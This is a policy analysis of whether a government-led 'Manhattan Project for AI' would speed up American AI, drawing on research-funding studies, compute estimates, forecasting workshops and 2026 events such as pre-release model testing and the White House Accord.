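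One study found that, on average, a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5% to 6% more of their own money on research, an effect known as crowding in. The $3.0 billion of defence research money that went to the American aerospace industry in 2002 drew in an estimated $1.9 billion more from companies.

Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries. This is good for the world, but a government that wants a lead in AI might also speed up its rivals by funding its own industry. The effect on economic growth was small. American defence research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, which raised annual productivity growth by an estimated 0.005 percentage points. The study did not compare defence research with other ways of supporting innovation, so its results do not show that defence research is the best way.

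Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied the whole American economy. They reviewed the major postwar changes in research funding at five federal agencies and selected those that were largely unexpected and unlikely to share causes with changes in productivity. They then tracked productivity for up to 15 years after each change, using data from 1948 to 2021.

Non-defence research did very well on this test. They estimate that a 1% increase in the accumulated stock of non-defence research directly raises output by about 0.06%. That stock is worth about 3.9% of GDP, so an extra dollar in it raises output by roughly $1.50 a year (0.06/0.039). Their own estimates of the annual return range from 140% to 210%.

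Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence that defence research produced lasting productivity gains within 15 years, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out either a large effect or none. More defence money goes into developing and improving particular products than into basic science, and secrecy keeps much of the work from civilian firms. The benefits may also take longer than 15 years to appear. The lack of clear productivity gains does not contradict Moretti and colleagues, because companies can spend more on research without becoming more productive soon afterwards. Fieldhouse and Mertens also saw private research rise after increases in defence funding, but the rise later reversed.

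These results strongly support public research in general, but they are a much weaker argument about a race. Even the gains from non-defence research became clear only after eight to 15 years, whereas the American lead in AI is about seven months.

### Narrow orders and open invitations

How a government asks for new technology matters, as well as how much it pays. The US Air Force's research programme for small businesses traditionally asked for specific products, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it also began running open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

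*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly missed one. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, so the two groups should have been much alike, and any later difference probably came from the award. The main sample was 2,283 firms that had never won an award from the programme before.

| Later outcome | Effect of an open award | Effect of a narrow award |
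|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | +11.4 percentage points | No gain |
| Venture capital investment | +12 percentage points | No gain |
| At least one patent | +8.9 percentage points | No gain |
| Another award from the same programme | No change | More likely |

Firms sometimes know about useful technology that the Air Force has never heard of, and an open competition lets them offer it. Winning one also helps a start-up persuade investors that the military might become a customer, while narrow awards mostly helped firms win more awards of the same kind. Anduril, a weapons company founded in 2017, got its first federal contract through an open competition in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by 2023.

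The open competitions attracted younger firms, but this does not seem to explain the results. Open awards also helped firms that had previously applied to narrow competitions, and narrow awards led to more patents when the request was less specific. Rathje worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in the reform's success. The awards were small, and open competitions probably suit software better than nuclear submarines, whose parts all have to fit together.

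### Chinese police data and facial recognition

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) is the study closest to modern AI. It examines whether access to police data helped Chinese facial-recognition companies make products for other customers. These companies need huge numbers of pictures of the same faces from different angles, which the police have. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

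They identified 7,837 facial-recognition firms and matched them to nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They compared two groups of firms that had won police contracts, rather than winners with non-winners, because a contract brings money, reputation and political connections as well as data. In one group, each firm's first police contract came from a place with an above-median number of new surveillance cameras per person. In the other, it came from a place with fewer. Both groups got the general benefits of a police contract, but the first got far more data.

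Over the next three years, the firms with more data released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, a 20.2% increase over the level before the contract. They also released 2.9 more products for government customers. The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts. The result held when the researchers left out Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections might matter most, and when they left out firms working for governments in their home province.

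A police contract could have reduced a firm's commercial output, because its engineers have to spend time on police work and the police data may only replace data the firm could have got elsewhere. But the firm can also use the police data, or an algorithm trained on it, in software for shops that want to recognise customers, and it learns to manage large amounts of data. Firms with more police data did write more data-management software, but differences in their ability to benefit from this explained very little of the gain in commercial products. The data, or the algorithms trained on it, therefore seem to have mattered most.

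The researchers counted software registrations, so they do not know how well the products worked or sold. The program they used to sort products by customer typically agreed with human labels only 72% of the time. Still, the difference between the two groups remained when they changed the method in many ways.

The same mechanism could work with general models only if a government had data that developers want, cannot get elsewhere and can use in commercial products. Police video met all three conditions. Developers of general models already have many other sources of data, so government files would probably make less difference. In the researchers' theory, government data may add nothing if private data is a good enough substitute. They suggest that the state also has an advantage in health records and satellite data. Such data could help a model diagnose disease or interpret images, but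 it would do less to improve its ability to program.

Intelligence archives contain material that developers cannot get elsewhere, but a commercial model trained on it could leak secrets to its users. An American company therefore could not sell what it learned from NSA intercepts in the way that Chinese firms could sell shops what they had learned from police cameras.

### What secrecy costs

Governments usually want to keep technology secret if it could give them power over rivals. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, roughly one in 25 of those filed. These inventors could not get a patent or disclose their invention without permission, and could go to prison for breaking the order. The office lifted almost all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

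An invention from 1940 might therefore have been secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to measure the effects of secrecy. He compared secret patents with ordinary ones of the same age and type, leaving out Manhattan Project patents, which stayed secret longer.

Firms that received many secrecy orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without government research contracts were affected most. Secrecy also slowed other inventors. Outside the government's contractors, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by later patents than those from 1940, after allowing for the age and type of invention. Most of the difference came from patents filed three or four years later, after which the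 difference faded. Gross concludes that secrecy deprived the country of a generation of follow-on inventions but did not permanently suppress the original ideas.

Gross also searched the catalogues of the chemical company DuPont for new chemical terms. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy appeared there, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but he thinks they more likely did less research, because small firms reacted most.

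The secrecy orders did keep technology out of public view. New technical words from secret patents suddenly became more common in books and other patents in 1945. Secrecy was less effective against spies, however. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 with help from people who had worked inside the Manhattan Project.

Gross found no detectable loss of later citations for the government's own research contractors. This may be because they could ask permission to share inventions with other trusted firms. A secret AI project could therefore keep moving quickly if its members shared their work with each other, while universities, start-ups and allies outside it fell behind.

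### How frontier AI compares

Government involvement has worked best when the goal was clear, private funding fell short, the state had something nobody else could supply, and enough people could contribute ideas and build on the results. Few projects met all these conditions. The Manhattan Project, for example, was extremely secret, but it brought many of the best physicists together and gave them several methods to try.

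Frontier AI has no goal as clear as a moon landing. People disagree about what would count as AGI or superintelligence, so a government might not know when it had succeeded, or whether to keep paying. It could set narrower goals, such as finding and fixing flaws in the software that runs the power grid. Even a clear goal does not guarantee success, as DARPA found with its self-driving vehicle.

The biggest difference between AI and the famous successes is the amount of private money already being spent. Bego (2026), in a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, notes that large American technology companies put more than $300 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025, and that governments have trouble competing with commercial investors. The crowding in that Moretti and colleagues found may not happen in AI, because experienced researchers and advanced chips are scarce. A government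 project that hired people from Anthropic and OpenAI would mostly move existing researchers rather than add new ones. That could still help if they worked better together, but the extra money alone would achieve less than it did in 1940.

Private funding is scarcer for work that customers will not pay for, such as protecting models from foreign spies or studying how to control them. It could also fall more generally. Bego reports that investors increasingly doubt whether frontier AI will earn back what it costs. If they stopped investing, a government could make much more difference than it can now.

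The government's most useful contributions may be its legal powers and its classified information. For example, it can approve power stations faster or tell developers which foreign hackers are trying to steal their models. The value of faster approvals depends on how much electricity shortages are holding developers back, which the next section examines. Government data looks less useful for general models than it was for facial recognition.

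AI companies already propose their own products to the government, much as firms do in the Air Force's open competitions. They also keep many of their methods secret, so official secrecy would change less for them than it did for inventors in 1940. It would still cut them off from some outside research and make it harder for people to change jobs.

A government might accept slower research at home if secrecy slowed its rivals more. Suppose secrecy cut the pace of American research by 10% and Chinese research by 30%. Over a year, the United States would make 10.8 months' worth of progress at the old pace and China 8.4. The American lead would grow by 2.4 months, even though AI would be advancing more slowly in both countries.

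## How much faster could a national project go?

A national project could speed up American AI by buying more chips, or by pooling the chips companies already own to train a single model. In 2025 two researchers estimated that a project on the scale of the moon landing could bring the growth of computing power forward by about two years. Private companies now spend far more than such a project would have, so most of the remaining gain would come from pooling their chips, which would save about a year at most.

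### Three kinds of national project

People use "Manhattan Project for AI" to mean different things. Under full nationalisation, the government would take over and run one or more companies, or at least their research teams and models. In a merged project, several companies would pool their staff and chips under one management that answered to the government. In a looser version, the companies would stay separate, and the government would give them money, protection from spies and priority access to scarce supplies, much as Operation Warp Speed did for vaccine makers.

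The best-known proposal uses the language of the Manhattan Project but mostly describes the looser version. It came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study how trade with China affects American security. In the first item of its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), the commission asks Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It defined AGI as AI that at least matches people in every kind of thinking and would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most people call superintelligence.

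The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges American suppliers to fill those orders before others. It did not name a budget.

Two of its members, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were still promoting the idea in February 2025, according to Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). That November the commission asked Congress to let China rent the most advanced chips through the cloud but not buy them, and to set a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030 (USCC, *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations*, 2025). One recommendation about technological competition with China was classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it concerned AGI. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter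 on China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to models. Radio Free Asia counted 30 recommendations that year and said the main subjects were AI, chips and data security.

Congress has become more interested in restraining AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the members who take office in January will work on data centres, safety rules for frontier models and jobs, and mentions bipartisan interest in banning superintelligence.

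### Epoch AI's estimate

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated how large a model the United States could train by the end of 2027 if it started at once and had full political support. They measured training in FLOP, the number of calculations the chips perform. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training Grok 3, the largest model at the time, took about 4 × 10²⁶.

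They began with money. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today. Spending on NASA peaked at about 0.8% during Apollo, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho took the Apollo figure for three years and assumed that 80% of it would go on hardware. A dollar bought chips capable of 2.2 × 10¹⁰ calculations a second, and they expected this to improve by 30% a year. The project's chips would therefore have a combined top speed of

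0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² calculations a second.

In practice, chips reach only about 40% of their top speed during training, but they can work twice as fast if they use less precise numbers. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

1.7 × 10²² × 0.4 × 2 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's sales to American buyers and assumed that one project got nearly all of those chips, the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100s. They estimated that this would allow a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, although the assumptions of their first calculation would give about 1.9 × 10²⁹. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹, or 500 times the compute used to train Grok 3.

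The largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 500-fold increase takes four and a half years, so the industry would have reached it in the second half of 2029 without a national project. An earlier Epoch AI study had examined whether such growth could continue long enough to reach 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade. Berg and Ho concluded that a national project could reach that scale by the end of 2027.

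They estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. They did not expect this to be a serious obstacle, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the Defense Production Act would let the government give the project priority for equipment.

Berg and Ho's power estimate is probably too low. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 27 million H100s would draw about 34 gigawatts before cooling. Newer chips are more efficient, which lowers the figure considerably. But Berg and Ho also seem to have multiplied it by 40% because the chips would reach only 40% of their top speed, and a chip running at that speed still draws most of its full power. Without this reduction, the project would need up to 18.5 gigawatts. It could spread the training over several sites, but finding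 that much power would still be a major task. Crowell & Moring report that American voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres in November 2026.

Getting the computing power two years early would not necessarily produce the AI two years early, because developers normally test a method at one scale before risking a much larger run, and these trials have to happen one after another. Berg and Ho think this may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than expected. They also acknowledge that a national project might begin during a war, for example over Taiwan, which could cut off the project's supply of chips.

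### The calculation with 2026 figures

Berg and Ho's budget no longer looks large next to current AI spending. Worldwide capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion a year. If the US share of that spending matches its 72% share of new AI compute, the United States spends about $720 billion a year, or roughly 2.4% of its GDP. That is three times the share of GDP that went to Apollo and six times the share that went to the Manhattan Project.

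Chip sales have grown too. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. At that rate, Nvidia's data-centre revenue would be some $430 billion a year worldwide. If American buyers account for the same 72%, their share is about $310 billion, well above the average of $230 billion a year that Berg and Ho projected for 2025 to 2027. Google's own chips would add to the $310 billion.

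A national project would also start later now. If the government started an Apollo-sized project in January 2027 with new money and no existing chips, it could do a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2029, allowing for cheaper chips. If the industry's largest runs kept growing fourfold a year from Grok 3, they would have reached about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by then, so the project would not have overtaken the companies.

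A government could instead add its money to theirs. If compute normally grows fourfold a year, multiplying it by k brings growth forward by 12 × log k / log 4 months. The table shows the results for several policies.

| Policy | Compute compared with before | Growth brought forward |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Manhattan-sized budget | 1.17 times | 1.4 months |
| Add an Apollo-sized budget | 1.34 times | 2.5 months |
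| Keep every new AI chip in the United States | 1.39 times | 2.8 months |
| Merge American compute into one project | 4 to 5 times | 12 to 14 months |

Even the small gains from extra money depend on more chips being made. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and new factories take years to build. If output is fixed in the meantime, a new buyer with $244 billion would mostly raise prices or take chips from other buyers. A DX rating would also change who gets chips first, not how many are made. The government could do more to increase supply by committing to buy chips from factories not yet built, but those chips would arrive near the end of the decade. Keeping every chip at home would cut off allies who are already uneasy about depending on Washington.

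Merging existing compute does not depend on new factories. Berg and Ho estimated that it would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, even if the government bought nothing. Their estimate fits with five companies owning most American AI compute, since pooling those companies' compute would give the largest of them at most five times what it had before.

But much of this compute is used to answer customers' questions. A project that used it all for training would shut down services that businesses and government agencies rely on, and would lose the revenue that pays for new chips. The gain would also come only once, because after the merger compute would grow at the old rate or more slowly.

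If compute were all that mattered and China did not respond, 13 extra months would extend the American lead from about seven months to about 20. But part of AI progress comes from better methods, which pooling chips does not directly produce. China could also pool its own companies' compute, which might be easier for its government because it has more control over them.

### One project or several

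Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, sets out the wider arguments for and against a merger. They found it very unclear whether centralising would be good overall. Their best guess was that it would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in the hands of a few people. They also doubted that it would be faster.

A single national project could be faster because it would end duplication. Rival companies now train similar models on similar data and often make the same discoveries separately, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with weaknesses in encryption. One project could run each experiment once and share the result with everyone working on it.

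Hadshar and Davidson weigh this against the greater bureaucracy and reduced innovation of a single project. Competing companies try different ideas, and an idea that one rejects can succeed at another. Japan's Fifth Generation project committed early to one approach and failed. The Manhattan Project pursued several at once, and a single AI project could do the same if its managers were willing to keep funding teams that seemed to be behind.

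Critics of centralisation also argue that a single project may be managed less well. The speed of research depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run first and when to abandon a failing one. With several companies, the country benefits from the best-run one. Suppose management quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The best of four companies will average 80, while a single project will average 50. A well-run merger would put the most successful managers in charge, but political appointment might not select them. According to TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen has similarly argued that the United States would lose the race if it nationalised AI, basing this on what organisations can do, not on ideology.

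The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to how much faster a national AI project could go, because hardly anyone in the West was working on a bomb before the government paid for it, whereas an AI project would replace several efforts that are already moving fast. Nuclear fusion may be a closer comparison. Research began with many competing designs, and most public money later went to one of them. Progress was slow for decades, although this may have been because the necessary magnets and materials did not exist yet.

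Hadshar and Davidson mention a compromise in which one project does the most expensive stage of training and tests the result for safety. Many private companies then adapt the model and compete to sell it. This would capture most of the benefit of pooling and keep competition in the later stages. But companies could no longer try a different approach to the first stage, where a new idea might matter most.

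A longer lead could also leave time to pause and deal with a safety problem, but a government that justified the merger as a way to beat China may find pausing politically difficult.

### What strict security would cost

Any national project would probably operate under much stricter security than AI companies do now. This would slow research in several ways.

Staff might need security clearances, which the US government normally grants only to citizens. Many leading AI researchers in the United States come from China, so a strict citizenship rule could exclude some of the people a project most needed. Research also depends on compute, so losing a quarter of its researchers might slow the project by less than a quarter. If output rose with the square root of the number of researchers, the project would be 13% slower. The slowdown would be greater if the project lost the few people who knew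 how to fix a failing training run.

Clearances also take time. If everyone had to wait 18 months, as Anthropic did for its top-secret clearance, the project would lose more time than it gained from pooling compute. It could avoid this by letting people work while officials checked them, but security would be weaker in the first months.

Secret projects also divide staff into compartments, so each person learns only what the job requires. A team of 500 people contains 124,750 pairs who could exchange ideas. If managers divide it into ten closed groups of 50, only 12,250 pairs remain, about a tenth. Research would not slow down tenfold, because most useful conversations happen between close colleagues. But someone working on training data might never hear that another group had already solved the same problem, which would bring back the duplication the merger was meant to end.

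Isolated networks create smaller delays every day. Researchers constantly download papers, code and data, and on an isolated network someone has to check each item and copy it across. Researchers could still use their own project's models to write code, but not a rival's newer model over the internet.

The table of gains from pooling suggests how much a project could slow down before it lost its advantage. If a merger brings AI progress forward by 13 months but security and bureaucracy then make research 20% slower, the project loses 2.4 months a year. It would take more than five years to fall behind where the companies would have been without the merger. If research is 50% slower, it would take just over two years. The slowdown matters less to someone who expects AI to automate its own development within two years than to someone who expects a long contest.

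Good security can also protect a lead. If China stole the best American model, the theft would erase a seven-month lead. By this simple estimate, losing 2.4 months a year to security measures is worthwhile if they prevent a theft that otherwise had more than about a one-in-three chance of happening that year.

A single project might not be the safest arrangement. Its supporters argue that several companies are only as secure as the weakest one. If each of four companies has a 20% chance of losing its model to spies in a given year, there is a 59% chance that at least one will. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a single project would be a more tempting target and attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. They also think the government could, in principle, protect several companies or require them to protect themselves. Either approach would keep foreign spies out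 without a merger, but would cause some of the same delays.

### How likely is a government-led project?

In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would end up in charge of building AGI. He expected frightened officials to begin asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. He thought AI would prove so decisive in war that they would have to say yes.

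Electricity is the main counterexample. Every tank and missile depends on it, yet no government started a secret national project to develop it. Armed forces buy electricity, steel and computers from an open industry and keep only the last steps secret, such as the design of a particular engine. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government controls almost every step. If AI is a general technology that is useful to an army only when combined with secret data and specialised software, the government can guard the data and software and leave the models to companies.

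Supporters of Aschenbrenner's view reply that a frontier model is harder to make than electricity and easier to steal. Its production depends on a few huge chip clusters, as the bomb's depended on a few enrichment plants, and a thief who copied the finished model would get most of its value.

Events so far give each side some support. Agencies mostly use commercial models and keep their secrets in separate databases, which fits the comparison with electricity. But when general models found weaknesses in encryption, the dangerous knowledge came directly from the companies' own research. The NSA responded by asking for a pause rather than taking over the work.

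Hadshar and Davidson also argue that rising costs need not leave only one developer. If selling AI brings in more than twice what it costs to develop, a second company can enter, split the revenue and still make a profit.

The most careful attempt to put a number on the question is *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, which describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The experts included people who had worked for the CIA, the Pentagon and AI companies. The organisers asked participants to assume that someone in the United States had built an AI that made research on better AI methods ten times as fast by the end of 2035, and to estimate how likely it was that a government-led project had built the first one.

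They counted a project as national only if the government decided when training started and stopped, and it also received the finished model to use as it chose. A company's training run would not count if the White House merely had the power to halt it and never used that power.

On average, the participants gave a probability of 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. They divided the total as follows:

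| Form of project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Several laboratories in a government-led consortium | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| A company nationalised partway through | 4% |
| A company legally compelled to do the work | 3% |

If there was a government-led project, they thought the chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control it was 46%.

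The organisers also showed participants the 35 past innovations described in the previous section. Weighting all five groups of cases equally gave a 59% chance of a government-led project. The participants' estimates were well below this. They mentioned Washington's preference for private enterprise, its shortage of technical staff and the difficulty of getting large sums from Congress. They also thought AI might reach the threshold too quickly and quietly for the government to react. The main reason they gave for expecting a project was fear that China was close to building such a system.

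The participants were very uncertain. Their 90% ranges ran from 11% to 61% on average, and three hours of discussion hardly changed anyone's estimate. The forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site that asked a similar question, was only 13% at the time. Private spending has since grown so much that a lack of money is a weaker reason for the government to step in, but the discoveries about encryption have given it a stronger security reason.

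The workshop's participants gave a national project about a one-in-three chance of getting there first, but some readers have taken the workshop as proof that such a project cannot work. One is the economist Sebastien Laye, in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). He would have the government set a clear goal and tests, fund a few risky projects, coordinate the supply of computing power and help companies keep out spies. He was certain that this would produce the tenfold research accelerator within a year, but offered no supporting calculation. On the figures for 2026, the money in his plan would add little, and coordinating computing power would bring a large gain only if companies gave up control of their chips.

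## Is government involvement now speeding AI up or slowing it down?

In 2026 the US government sped up its own use of AI, did little to speed up research at the frontier, and delayed the wide release of at least three American models by weeks. Its policy in 2025 was to remove obstacles, but by June 2026 officials were also arranging to examine models before release. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, described this change as a "more cautious, custodial stance". China's government also has mixed effects, because it subsidises computing but presses developers to use weaker chips.

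### Land, power and the Genesis Mission

A government can help developers by letting them build sooner. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to shorten federal reviews of large data centres and their power supply, and to open federal land to them. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. It hoped to have data centres running there by the end of 2027, so these sites can hardly explain how fast AI advanced in 2026. Most data centres also stand on private land, where local authorities, power companies and voters have much of the say over what gets built.

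Suppose faster permits let companies run 10% more compute than they otherwise could. Compute usually grows fourfold a year, so this would bring growth forward by only about 0.8 months. Permits would matter much more if half of all new chips were sitting unused for lack of electricity, because doubling the compute in use would bring growth forward by six months.

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. Trump launched it in November 2025 with an order that compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. The Energy Department is to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories, train models on the data, and let AI agents plan and run experiments. The department aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. By December 2025 it had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic,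 Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. The order called for a first demonstration on at least one scientific problem by August 2026.

Genesis is meant to speed up physics, chemistry and energy research, and it relies on companies for much of its AI. It could still help frontier developers indirectly, for example by finding better materials for chips, but that would take years.

### Buying models and guarding them

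Government purchases make up too little of the companies' revenue to pay for much research, but they do affect how soon officials can use the results. The June memorandum on national security reflected a growing view in the White House that agencies were moving too slowly on AI, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Eight companies have agreed to supply classified networks, and the CIA now gets some new models within ten days of release. But the government also deprived itself of good models when the Pentagon banned Claude and when parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5.

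The memorandum also calls for high-security computing facilities and a reserve of outside experts (DeCesare, 2026, *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean*). Such facilities could let agencies run the newest models on secret data and make the models harder for spies to copy. So far these plans are only instructions, and secure data centres take years to build.

Help against theft may be more valuable, because intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that companies cannot find out themselves. The memorandum directs the defence secretary and the NSA's director to work with developers on preventing theft and copying. The government has publicly accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation and charged one OpenAI employee over a hidden recording device. Neither step shows that Chinese developers now get less. The public may never learn about thefts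 that officials prevent or thefts that nobody notices.

### The order of 2 June

The White House invited AI executives to see Trump sign an executive order on frontier models in late May, then abruptly postponed the signing, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump later signed an almost identical order. The main change was to the time officials would have with a model. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order set a limit of 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR.

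*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and government choose together. Those partners can then use the model to find and fix flaws before hackers get a similar model.

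All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement. The administration had finalised the scheme by early August, according to The Yeshiva World's *White House Plans Voluntary Security Testing Of Advanced AI Models* (2026). Later that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said talks with developers were under way but, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026), did not say whether any company had yet given the NSA an unreleased model.

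A 30-day wait delays public release but does not necessarily delay research, because the developer can use the finished model internally and start on the next one. If every American model waited a month, the delays would not add up. The public frontier would stay one month behind where it could have been, and the seven-month lead over China in public models would fall to six. A 90-day wait would have cut it to four. But the order limits only the wait before trusted partners get the model, so the public might wait longer.

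The White House told developers in August that the scheme would not cover open-weight models. This spares their developers any delay, but it also leaves out the models that nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was testing unreleased models before the NSA. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards for testing. But a Georgetown researcher pointed out in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) that CAISI has far fewer technical staff and much less compute than the companies. Its small team could delay releases if developers have to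 wait for its results.

### How voluntary is it?

The government showed within two weeks that it could still stop a release. In mid-June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline to comply. On 26 June, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that a small group of defenders could use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of the two, was still unavailable. The same day, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the normal way to release a model.

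Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, examined the research behind the action against Fable and found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also posed. He called the action "about the dumbest thing" a government trying to beat China could do. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing who could use a model without any law or set process. Her objection would apply even if the officials were right about the danger.

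In July a White House official told CNBC that the government neither approves nor rejects AI models and that companies still decide when to release them, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. By contrast, VandeHei wrote in December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime.

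Axios is the only source for the claim about rejected models. VandeHei did not name the models, give dates or say what legal power officials used. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may be two of the "several" rejected models. If so, there may be few secret cases. Other outlets have confirmed only that the NSA plays a large part in the voluntary scheme and that it asked companies to pause or restrict their research on breaking encryption.

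Both accounts could be true if officials object to a model and the company then chooses to hold it back. A company has good reason to agree because it has seen the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign users and the Pentagon declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

### The Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI). The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and to make sure they do not break into other systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists three further layers of checks: an internal team, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board.

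Trump called the Accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) pointed out that it has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

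The companies agreed on dates at a White House meeting on 3 December. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

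These promises should hardly slow companies down at first. The auditors have no deadline, so a company could hire one in December and release a model in January before the auditor had reported. The Accord might even speed companies up if Congress decides it makes stricter laws unnecessary. It would slow a company down if an auditor found a serious problem and the board refused to release a model until engineers had fixed it.

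### Why an intelligence official is in charge

Five days after the signing, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

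VandeHei infers that the NSA's hidden work on models almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and only the NSA has the staff to test top models and handle a crisis over encryption. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies had wanted a bigger role in evaluating models, which fits his inference.

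Clayton's present job fits the testing of models, but his earlier career may have mattered as well. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that he is a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, from 2017 to 2020. That experience fits the Accord, because outside auditors and independent board committees are standard tools for supervising companies that sell shares to the public.

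He does not seem inclined to slow companies down. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Officials said the task force would leave the industry to manage most of the risk.

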